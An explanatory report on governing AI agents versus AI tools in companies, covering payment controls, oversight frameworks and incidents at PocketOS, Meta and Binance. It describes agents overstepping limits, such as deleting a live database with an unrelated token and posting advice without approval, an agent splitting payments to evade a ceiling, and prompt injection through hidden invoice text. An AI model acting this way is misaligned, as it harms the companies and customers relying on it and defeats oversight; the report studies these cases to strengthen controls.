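# AI as a Tool or as an Agent: How the Choice Shapes Corporate Oversight

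## What separates an AI tool from an AI agent inside a company?

An artificial intelligence (AI) tool produces something for a person to use, such as a draft letter or a sales forecast, and its output has no effect until that person acts on it. An AI agent chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using other software, for example to send the letter, change the customer record or move the money. Corporate oversight of AI developed around tools. Many companies now run agents as well, and some of the rules they wrote for tools depend on a person taking a step that an agent can skip.

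A company could build an assistant for supplier invoices in three versions. Suppose a supplier emails a bill for £4,800. In the drafting version, the assistant reads the bill, compares it with the purchase order and fills in a payment form. A clerk checks the form, logs in to the bank and sends the money. In the approval version, the assistant has its own access to the payment system. It prepares the payment but sends it only when the clerk presses a button. In the self-paying version, the assistant reads the bill, judges it to be in order and pays without waiting for approval, and the clerk finds the entry in the ledger the next morning.

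If the assistant misreads the bill as £48,000, the drafting version puts the mistake in a form, and the clerk has to handle the figure before any money moves. In the approval version, the clerk no longer makes the payment but only approves it with one click, and someone who approves two hundred payments a day may not look hard at each. In the self-paying version, the money leaves before anyone could notice the mistake. The same AI model, with the same error rate, could run all three versions.

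Many company controls on AI rest on the tool assumption, which is that a person stands between the AI's output and its effect. For example, companies commonly tell staff to check AI output before relying on it. That instruction fits the drafting version well. It fits the approval version only as far as the clerk reads what they are approving, and in the self-paying version nobody is there to follow it. National cyber agencies make a similar distinction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the output of generative AI as "intended for human use or action" and agents as systems that can plan and act without human intervention.

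### The parts of an agent and how it works through a task

An agent includes more than the model people usually picture. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists an agent's parts, starting with three that an ordinary chatbot application also has. The model, usually a large language model, reads and produces text. The instructions, written in plain language, set the agent's role and limits, such as "pay only invoices that match a purchase order". The memory holds information from earlier work, such as which suppliers the company has paid before.

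An agent can also plan a series of steps and use software tools, which are functions that the model can call to look something up or change something. A software tool is a component that an agent uses, whereas an AI tool is a whole system. Permissions limit what each software tool can do. For example, a payment function might work only for approved suppliers, or only up to £5,000. Most companies also put controls around the whole agent, such as filters and human approvals, and log what it does.

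The model cannot reach the bank by itself, because all it produces is text. A surrounding program does the reaching. In the self-paying version, a run might go like this:

1. A new email arrives in the invoice mailbox. This is the trigger, the condition on which the designers set the agent to start. The program passes the model its instructions, the text of the email and anything relevant from memory.
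2. The model replies with a request to look up the purchase order. The program checks that the agent has permission to use that function, runs it and returns the result to the model as more text.
3. The model compares the two amounts, finds that they match and requests the supplier's bank details.
4. The model requests a payment of £4,800. The program checks the request against the £5,000 ceiling and passes it to the payment system, which sends the money.
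5. The model requests a ledger entry and then reports that it has finished, and the program ends the run.

Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. If the purchase order had been missing, the model might have searched old emails, written to the supplier, or paid anyway because the last four bills looked the same. Older automation, such as a standing order, also pays without a person, and IMDA points out that software agents, including ones that follow fixed rules, are not new. But a manager can read a fixed rule in advance and know what it will do, while an agent built on a language model chooses its steps as it runs. Most business systems that use such agents also use fixed rules for part of the work.

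An agent also bases each step on the text of earlier steps, so mistakes carry over into later ones. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure early in a run and then orders far too much or too little stock because of it. With a drafting tool, a person could have questioned the figure before anyone placed an order.

### Credentials, permissions and hidden instructions

Like an employee, an agent needs access to a company's systems to act in them. In access control, a principal is any person or program that a system recognises and can grant rights to. A credential is the password, key or token that proves to the system which principal is making a request. The drafting version of the invoice assistant needs no credential for the bank, because the clerk uses their own. The other two versions need one, and anyone who steals it can also pay invoices.

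Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. It is easy to neglect because broad access saves trouble at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. It also describes a more serious hypothetical case, in which a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who breaks into a minor software tool connected to the agent gains all that access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

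In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads, and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system. This works because instructions, emails and lookup results all reach the model as text. A fraudster could add a line to an invoice, in white type on a white page, stating that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The drafting version would then produce a form with an unfamiliar account on it, while the self-paying version may pay the fraudster. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general point that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has the software tools to do so.

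### Action space and autonomy

The three invoice versions differ in two separate kinds of freedom. The first, which IMDA calls action space, is the set of actions an agent can take. Its software tools and its permissions on them determine this set. The second is autonomy, or how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. Autonomy depends on whether the instructions set a fixed procedure or leave matters to the agent's judgement, and on how often a person has to approve something.

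The approval version has a larger action space than the drafting version because the assistant gains the power to pay. Moving to the self-paying version raises autonomy without changing the action space. If the approval step is only a sentence in the agent's instructions ("always ask the clerk first"), the agent already has the power to pay, and the only safeguard is the model following that instruction. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such limits, and prefers approvals that the surrounding system enforces.

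IMDA shows that the two vary independently with four versions of a software-engineering agent. The right-hand column below applies the same scheme to invoices.

| Action space and autonomy | Software-engineering agent (IMDA) | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small action space, little autonomy | Lists the contents of folders; needs approval to open a file; cannot write to files or use the web | Opens one invoice at a time, each with the clerk's approval; cannot pay |
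| Small action space, much autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write to files or reach outside systems | Searches the whole ledger for duplicate bills in whatever way it chooses; cannot change or pay anything |
| Large action space, little autonomy | Browses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Can pay any supplier, but waits for the clerk every time |
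| Large action space, much autonomy | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and releases it independently | Pays any supplier on its own judgement |

The ledger search is hard to classify as only a tool or only an agent. It is an agent by the definition above because it plans its own work and may run for an hour without human input. But it is also a tool, since its report on duplicate bills changes nothing until someone acts on it. Tool and agent are better understood as the ends of a range, with most business systems somewhere between them.

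Commercial products also vary along both dimensions. Stein contrasts the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, which stop for the user's input at most steps, with the coding agent Claude Code, which users can set to complete many steps from a single request. The size of the action space depends heavily on the kind of software tool the agent is given. A function that only transfers money to approved suppliers adds one action, while control of a web browser adds nearly everything a person could do at the same keyboard. A company that grants browser control can no longer list everything the agent can do.

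The degree of human involvement also varies, and IMDA describes four levels. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person reviews every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment over a set amount. At the fourth, it works alone, and people may audit its actions afterwards. An invoice assistant that pays small bills by itself and asks about large ones falls between the approval version and the self-paying version, and many finance departments would probably find that arrangement natural.

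A single agent can occupy several positions at once. IMDA includes the case of Dayos, an automation company that replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos sorted the tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. The agent proposes a fix, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the underlying platform, so its case is stronger evidence that the arrangement is workable than that it is safe. The case also shows that human confirmation can be a weak check, because access requests fall into the lightest tier,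 where the person confirming is the one who wanted the access.

The distinction between a tool and an agent is therefore useful for oversight when applied to individual actions. There is a single answer to whether Dayos's agent can reset a password without an engineer, but not to whether the company runs a tool or an agent overall.

### Three meanings of "treating AI as an agent"

The word "agent" is also ambiguous because it had other meanings before software developers adopted it. A company that says it treats its AI as an agent could mean any of three things.

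In the technical sense used so far, an agent is software that acts. It holds credentials, calls software tools and changes records. Even this sense is used loosely. IMDA notes that no agreed definition exists, and *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, found that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how developers build the system around it. This confusion matters because, in the invoice example, a rule based only on the model's capability would treat the drafting version and the self-paying version alike.

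In law, an agent represents someone else, called the principal, and can create obligations for them. In access control, "principal" means nearly the opposite. The self-paying assistant is a principal in the bank's computer system because it has its own rights there, but a lawyer would consider the company the principal. Whether software can legally be an agent at all is a separate question that can't be determined from access settings.

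In the organisational sense, "agent" describes how a company presents the assistant. The company may give it a human name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart, and speak of it as a colleague. This doesn't change what the software can do, but it may change how carefully people check its work. For example, a company could call the drafting version "Maya from Accounts" even though it couldn't make payments.

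A company can accept the technical meaning of "agent" without treating the system as a representative or a member of staff, because nothing in the way the system works requires either. It can record the invoice assistant as a program with its own credential and a payment limit, state in its policies that every payment is the company's own act, and list the system in its software inventory under the responsible manager's name.

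### How many companies use agents

Estimates of agent use in 2026 vary widely depending on who is surveyed and what is counted. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, run between 4 May and 8 June. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed flat at 22%. The survey defined agents fairly strictly, as systems able to plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously, but it relied on what individuals said about their employers.

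*AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) gives a more modest picture, based on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms conducted between late February and early April and weighted by size and sector. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. Of those users, 85% had text-generation tools, but only 25% had coding tools or AI agents, which the survey combined into one category. That 25% comes to about 17% of all firms of that size. The French sample includes many businesses with a few dozen staff, which probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys. In both, the usual use of AI at work is still a chatbot whose text a person reads.

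Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available software tools for agents and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools in the last group rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. Stein based the estimate on downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Because 90% of the downloads related to software development, the trend may not apply to finance or personnel departments.

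Not all companies that already have agents want to give them more autonomy. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% either let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure was 75% in July. So large a drop in one month may reflect who answered as much as any change of mind, but even in August a majority were willing to remove human review from at least some decisions.

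## Which company controls assume that a person acts on the AI's output?

In auditing, a control is any rule or mechanism a company uses to prevent mistakes and misuse or to catch them in time. Companies commonly apply seven controls to AI. They approve a system before it goes live, validate the model, assess the vendor, publish an acceptable-use policy, ask users to review the output, separate duties in finance, and periodically check who has access to what. Each control assumes at some point that a person acts on the AI's output, though some need only a small change when the system starts to act itself.

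### Approval, validation and vendor assessment

Before deployment, a committee or risk manager reviews the system's purpose, data and users. That is enough to judge the risk of the drafting version of the invoice assistant. An agent is harder to judge in a single review, because a developer can change its software tools and permissions in an afternoon. Suppose a company approves the drafting version in March and connects it to the bank in June. The model, the vendor and the entry in the software inventory stay the same, so people may not think to go back to the committee. The control still works if the committee approves a list of permitted actions as well as a purpose, and any addition to the list needs a new approval.

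Model validation, in which experts test whether a model performs as expected, is most developed in banking. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US bank regulators, divides the work into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example predicted loan defaults with actual ones. Ongoing monitoring checks whether performance holds up as customers and markets change. The guidance traces model risk to "decisions made based on model output". That wording allows for automated decisions, but it separates the output from the decision, and validation tests the output.

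A 1% error rate matters more when the errors are payments, and errors accumulate over a long run. If each of twenty steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 82% of runs will be error-free (0.99^20). A validator who tests single answers would report 99% accuracy. Validating an agent therefore requires testing whole runs, with the software tools connected to a copy of the real systems. Even then, the agent may later take a route that no tester tried.

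Vendor assessment checks a supplier's security, its contract terms and how it handles the company's data. With an AI tool, the main exposure is the data that the company sends out. A vendor's agent also holds credentials to the company's own systems, and its behaviour there changes when the vendor updates the model. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may keep their code, data and methods private, but still treats validation and continued monitoring of their products as sound practice. A company can't do this with an annual questionnaire if the model changes every few weeks. It would need advance notice of updates, or a set of test tasks to rerun after each one.

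### Policies, output review and access review

An acceptable-use policy sets out which AI systems staff may use, what data they may enter and what they must check before relying on a result. These duties fall on people, so the policy binds nobody when an email triggers the self-paying assistant and no member of staff is using it. Copying the policy into the agent's instructions is a weak substitute, for the reason IMDA gives. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a technical report on evaluating company agents, recommends enforcing policy while the agent plans, selects a software tool and fills in the details of an action, because a check on the finished response comes too late. The rules for staff still apply, and most companies will probably want to add one on who may set up an agent and what they may connect it to.

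User review is the control that most openly assumes a person acts on the AI's output. The version that drafts payments gives the clerk the payment form itself to review, but the version that pays on its own gives her a message that it has paid 41 invoices. However carefully she reads that message, she learns only what the agent reported. To check the work, she has to open the ledger and the bank statement, and by then she can only try to recover a wrong payment. An approval step lets the clerk review payments before they are made, but this works only if she still reads what she approves.

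In a periodic access review, managers receive a list of accounts every few months and confirm that each holder still needs each permission. This catches people who have left or changed jobs. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that companies designed their access management mainly for human users, and that software accounts of all kinds now outnumber those users by more than 80 to 1. A manager who knows roughly what a payroll clerk does can tell whether the clerk needs the pension records, but may have no idea which permissions an agent used last week, or why.

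The review also checks each permission separately. As Kurtz and Krawiecka point out, a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. An agent in a personnel department might have good reasons both to read salary files and to email outside recruiters. Most employees with both permissions would know not to send salary files to recruiters. An agent might attach one because a recruiter asked what the job pays, even though a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with either permission. A quarterly review can also leave an unneeded permission open for three months, long enough for an agent to use it thousands of times.

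### One agent on both sides of a payment

Separation of duties is much older than AI. In a finance department, a clerk usually enters the supplier, account number and amount of a payment, and a manager checks the entry against the invoice and purchase order before approving it. The payment system rejects any payment entered and approved under the same login. This way, the manager may notice a mistake that the clerk missed, and a dishonest clerk can't steal without the manager's help.

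Suppose the company gives the clerk an agent that reads invoices and enters payments under her login. It works well, and a few months later the manager, who has two hundred approvals a day, connects the same agent to his own queue and tells it to approve any payment that matches the paperwork. The payment system still receives two different logins for every payment, so it accepts them all.

Then an invoice arrives with the fraudster's hidden line about a change of bank. The agent reads the line while working for the clerk and enters the new account number. It then opens the same invoice on the manager's behalf, finds that the account number matches the entry, and approves the payment, which goes to the fraudster. The log shows that the clerk entered the payment at 10:02 and the manager approved it at 10:03, so an auditor who tests the control by looking for two different names will find nothing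 wrong.

Replacing two independent checkers with one agent can let through many more faulty bills. If the clerk overlooks one faulty bill in 50 and the manager, checking independently, overlooks one in 20, together they let through one in 1,000. An agent that overlooks one in 50 and makes both checks on the same document will probably overlook the same bills twice, so the rate stays close to one in 50. That is up to twenty times as many bad payments, even though the agent overlooks fewer faulty bills than the manager did. The company also loses protection against fraud, because a thief who once had to corrupt two people now has to mislead only one model.

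Two agents with separate logins would offer limited protection if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, because a sentence that misleads the first is likely to mislead the second. A second check is valuable when it relies on something the first did not. For example, a simple program could compare the account number with a list of supplier accounts that the agent cannot edit, and hold any mismatch until someone calls the supplier on the number already on file. The company could also let the agent enter payments but never approve them. To enforce that, the payment system must distinguish the agent from the clerk, which it can't do while the agent uses her login.

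Sure describes a similar case, in which a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the payment has the required approval. The report also distinguishes evidence from control, since a log can prove what happened without proving that anything would have stopped a bad payment. The company in the example above has a complete log but no working control.

### What the general frameworks cover

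The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions. An organisation sets policies and responsibilities ("govern"), works out the context and risks of each system ("map"), assesses those risks ("measure") and acts on them ("manage"). None of these functions requires a person to act on the system's output. The framework applies to systems with varying levels of autonomy, and it recommends a way to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. However, it lacks detail on agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka, who call it the de facto standard for AI governance in the United States, find that it does not list the risks that arise from AI systems having identities and access. A company could work through all four functions for its invoice agent and still let the agent use the clerk's login.

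ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned reference page, calls it the "certifiable complement" to NIST's framework, meaning that an outside auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate covers the management system, including its policies, roles and reviews. It gives customers and insurers evidence that the company has a process for assessing AI, but not that a particular agent has sensible permissions.

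US bank guidance on model risk is more specific, but its current version excludes agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators replaced SR 11-7, the letter banks had worked under since 2011, with SR 26-2, whose three-part validation appears above. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. Even without the footnote, the guidance would fit agents badly, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, while an agent can take actions such as making a payment. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices.

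In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed the guidance's narrow scope and said she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers would have to resolve many of their concerns about agents on their own. The regulators planned to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, but had not yet done so when the consultancy CRA discussed the request in July in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In September, Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the regulators.

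In November one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its bank examiners a framework that does cover agents. The framework calls AI "super intelligence," following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to it and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. By its reasoning, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The same reasoning would put the invoice assistant that pays invoices itself in a higher risk class than the drafting version.

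The framework also replaces "human review" with two more exact concepts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes them: a human "in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may also document which actions a system can take, who or what may invoke it and when someone should suspend it, before deployment and after any material change. Documenting these again after a change would catch a drafting assistant that someone later connects to the bank.

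However, the OCC wrote all this for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document, and the document creates no enforceable standards. A US bank that runs a payment agent can therefore learn what an examiner may ask, but no model-risk guidance applies to the agent.

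### Software that acted before AI agents

Companies have not always governed software as passive. Singapore's general AI governance framework of 2020, a forerunner of IMDA's framework for agents, distinguished systems in which a person makes the final decision, systems that a person supervises and can take over, and systems that run without human involvement. It tied the choice among them to the likelihood and severity of harm. Finance had gone further. Stockbrokers' computers were sending orders to exchanges without human approval long before language models existed, and regulators responded by requiring limits that the computers applied automatically.

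The main US rule is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. They must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The first compliance date was in July 2011, about a year before the accident that people most often cite in support of the rule.

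The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a broker whose trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of Knight's programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

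In July 2012 Knight installed new code in place of Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which received 212 small customer orders. It kept sending orders to the market for each of them because no counter stopped it once enough shares had traded. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in others, which it had sold without owning. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

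Knight's warnings reached people who had no reason or no means to act on them. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts, lagged when trading was heavy and was not connected to the program that sent the orders. Although Knight traded by machine, its last safeguard relied on the tool assumption that somebody would read the monitoring program's output, understand it and act on it.

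The staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused Power Peg to start on those as well.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* records that Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The settlement also required an independent consultant to review, among other things, how Knight linked its firm-wide capital limits to the entry of orders, so that the limits would apply automatically before a trade.

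Knight's compliance review is perhaps the most useful part of the order for a company that now has AI agents. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A finance department that reviewed its payment controls the same way would confirm that every payment had two logins but miss that the same agent was using both.

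### What carries over from automated trading

Most of the remedies for Knight's failures would work on agents with little change. The limit should sit outside the program it restrains, at the last point before an action takes effect. It should also cover totals. Knight capped the price of individual orders, but that didn't help against millions of them, and an agent with a £5,000 ceiling per payment could likewise pay the same £4,800 bill a thousand times. A separate program can compare outgoing payments with incoming invoices and stop the agent if they don't match. The staff on duty need the authority to disconnect the agent before they understand the fault, and some practice in doing so. A second person should check each change to the agent's permissions, since a second technician at Knight could have found the missed server.

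These measures are less effective for agents than for trading programs, because trading programs follow fixed rules. Power Peg's fault was repeatable, and the SEC noted that a retest in 2005 could have revealed it. An agent built on a language model may pass a test and then handle a similar case differently, so testing can reduce the risk but can't rule out a failure in the same way.

A fixed program that hits a limit also cannot look for a way around it. An agent with a £5,000 ceiling and a bill for £12,000 might ask the clerk for help, or it might make three payments of £4,000, since its goal is to pay the bill and each payment is within its permissions. A limit on the total paid to each supplier would catch that workaround, but someone has to anticipate it first. An agent is also open to prompt injection, while an order router is not.

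Trading is also unusually easy to limit because its terms are numerical. A program can compare the price and quantity of a share order with a ceiling in a fraction of a second, and it can check a refund or a payment the same way. A promise to a customer or a new contract clause has no such number to check. A company can cap how many emails an agent sends in an hour, but to control what those emails commit the company to, it has to restrict what the agent may send or have someone read the emails first.

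## What went wrong in documented incidents?

Like Knight's router, some AI agents have done damage that their owners had to explain in public. One of the fullest accounts comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran the agent on Claude Opus 4.6, a top-tier model from Anthropic. On Friday 24 April 2026 the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes away from live data. The main source for what followed is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

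The agent ran into a credential mismatch that blocked its task. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that Railway keeps for a customer. To do so it needed a token that Railway would accept, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that nobody at PocketOS knew it also gave access to everything else, including deleting volumes.

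The agent sent a short command containing the token to Railway's application programming interface (API), which programs use to give Railway instructions. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live records of PocketOS's customers. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups on Railway disappeared too. Crane says Railway stored them on the same volume, and he quotes its documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe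 was still billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes this wait as a 30-hour outage, but by the time Crane posted, his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

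Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. Abdelwahab disagrees with Crane about the backups. He writes that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen.

The two also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says this one had the broadest access because the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A writer for The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, tried the process for *Empty Pockets* and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. PocketOS could therefore have limited the damage to one environment, but it could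 not have created a token limited to changing live domains.

Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. Immediate execution is reasonable for a script with fixed steps, but the agent used the same API for a deletion it had chosen during the run. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

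### The agent's explanation of itself

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane presented this reply as a written confession, and much of the press repeated it. The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked for an explanation produces a plausible one from the text in its context, which here included the rules and Crane's question. It adds that, with the right prompting, the agent would also confess to something it had not done.

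That objection affects only some of the claims. Railway's account supports what was reported about the token and the deletion command, and Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The claim that the agent believed only staging was at risk rests on text it generated afterwards. The claim that it was trying to fix the credential mismatch also rests largely on such text, although it fits the order of events. The messages the agent produced before it sent the command would be better evidence, but Crane's post does not include them.

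The rule the agent claimed to have broken is also narrower than its confession suggests. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume without using Git, a program that tracks versions of code. A sensible employee would have understood that the rule also covered deleting a database. Crane, like IMDA, concluded that instructions alone are too weak a limit, and wants limits enforced in the tokens and the API.

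Cursor also had protections that might have stopped the command. Crane cites its advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems. According to The Daily WTF, the documentation describes more limited protections. Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own functions, but it relies on a person to approve each action by other companies' functions, and users can turn that approval off. The Daily WTF assumes that PocketOS had done so. Crane does not describe his settings, so it is unclear whether a person would have had a chance to refuse the command.

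### Wrong advice at Meta

An agent caused a serious security incident at Meta without touching the exposed data. In March 2026 a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The Information, a technology news site that saw internal messages and an incident report, found that the agent then posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was meant to see the reply, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*.

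The advice was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. As a result, employees without permission could access sensitive company and user data. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026). Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information and said that no user data had been mishandled.

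Some later reports attribute more to the agent. *Meta Grapples With Rogue AI After Massive Internal Data Leak* describes it as bypassing human oversight and taking "unauthorized actions". The Information's account, which is closer to the documents, supports only one unauthorised action, the forum post. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had done nothing beyond responding, according to Techyes' *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (2026). Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but its description matches The Information's account.

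In the step that exposed the data, the agent worked like an AI tool. It gave bad advice, and a person acted on it. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, points out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent didn't need privileged access, only someone who trusted it.

The agent's unapproved post removed an earlier check. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer might have spotted the mistake or decided not to pass the advice on. Meta could restore that check by having the forum hold an agent's posts until the person who requested them agrees. This wouldn't protect the company from bad advice given by people, but having a second engineer review any change that affects access to user data would protect against bad advice from both people and agents.

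How much of the incident the agent caused is less clear. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, citing The Information, says that Meta's internal report mentioned other issues that contributed to the breach, without specifying them. One employee following one piece of advice probably shouldn't have been able to open so much data to colleagues, and those issues may explain why that was possible.

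### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and with whom.

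In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company put him through several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, and then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

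Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets, and then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

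Constantin does not describe how the attackers used the AI tool or what it could reach, so it is unclear whether the tool was an agent. If it had more access than the engineer whose computer they controlled, it may have acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. If it had only the engineer's access, it may just have helped the attackers work faster.

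In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. That fits the sequence of events, since fake recruiters and infected downloads are old methods and the last step depended on stolen credentials.

Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). A company with a similar internal tool could also examine what an intruder could do with it from an ordinary employee's laptop, which an access review listing only the tool's authorised users would not show.

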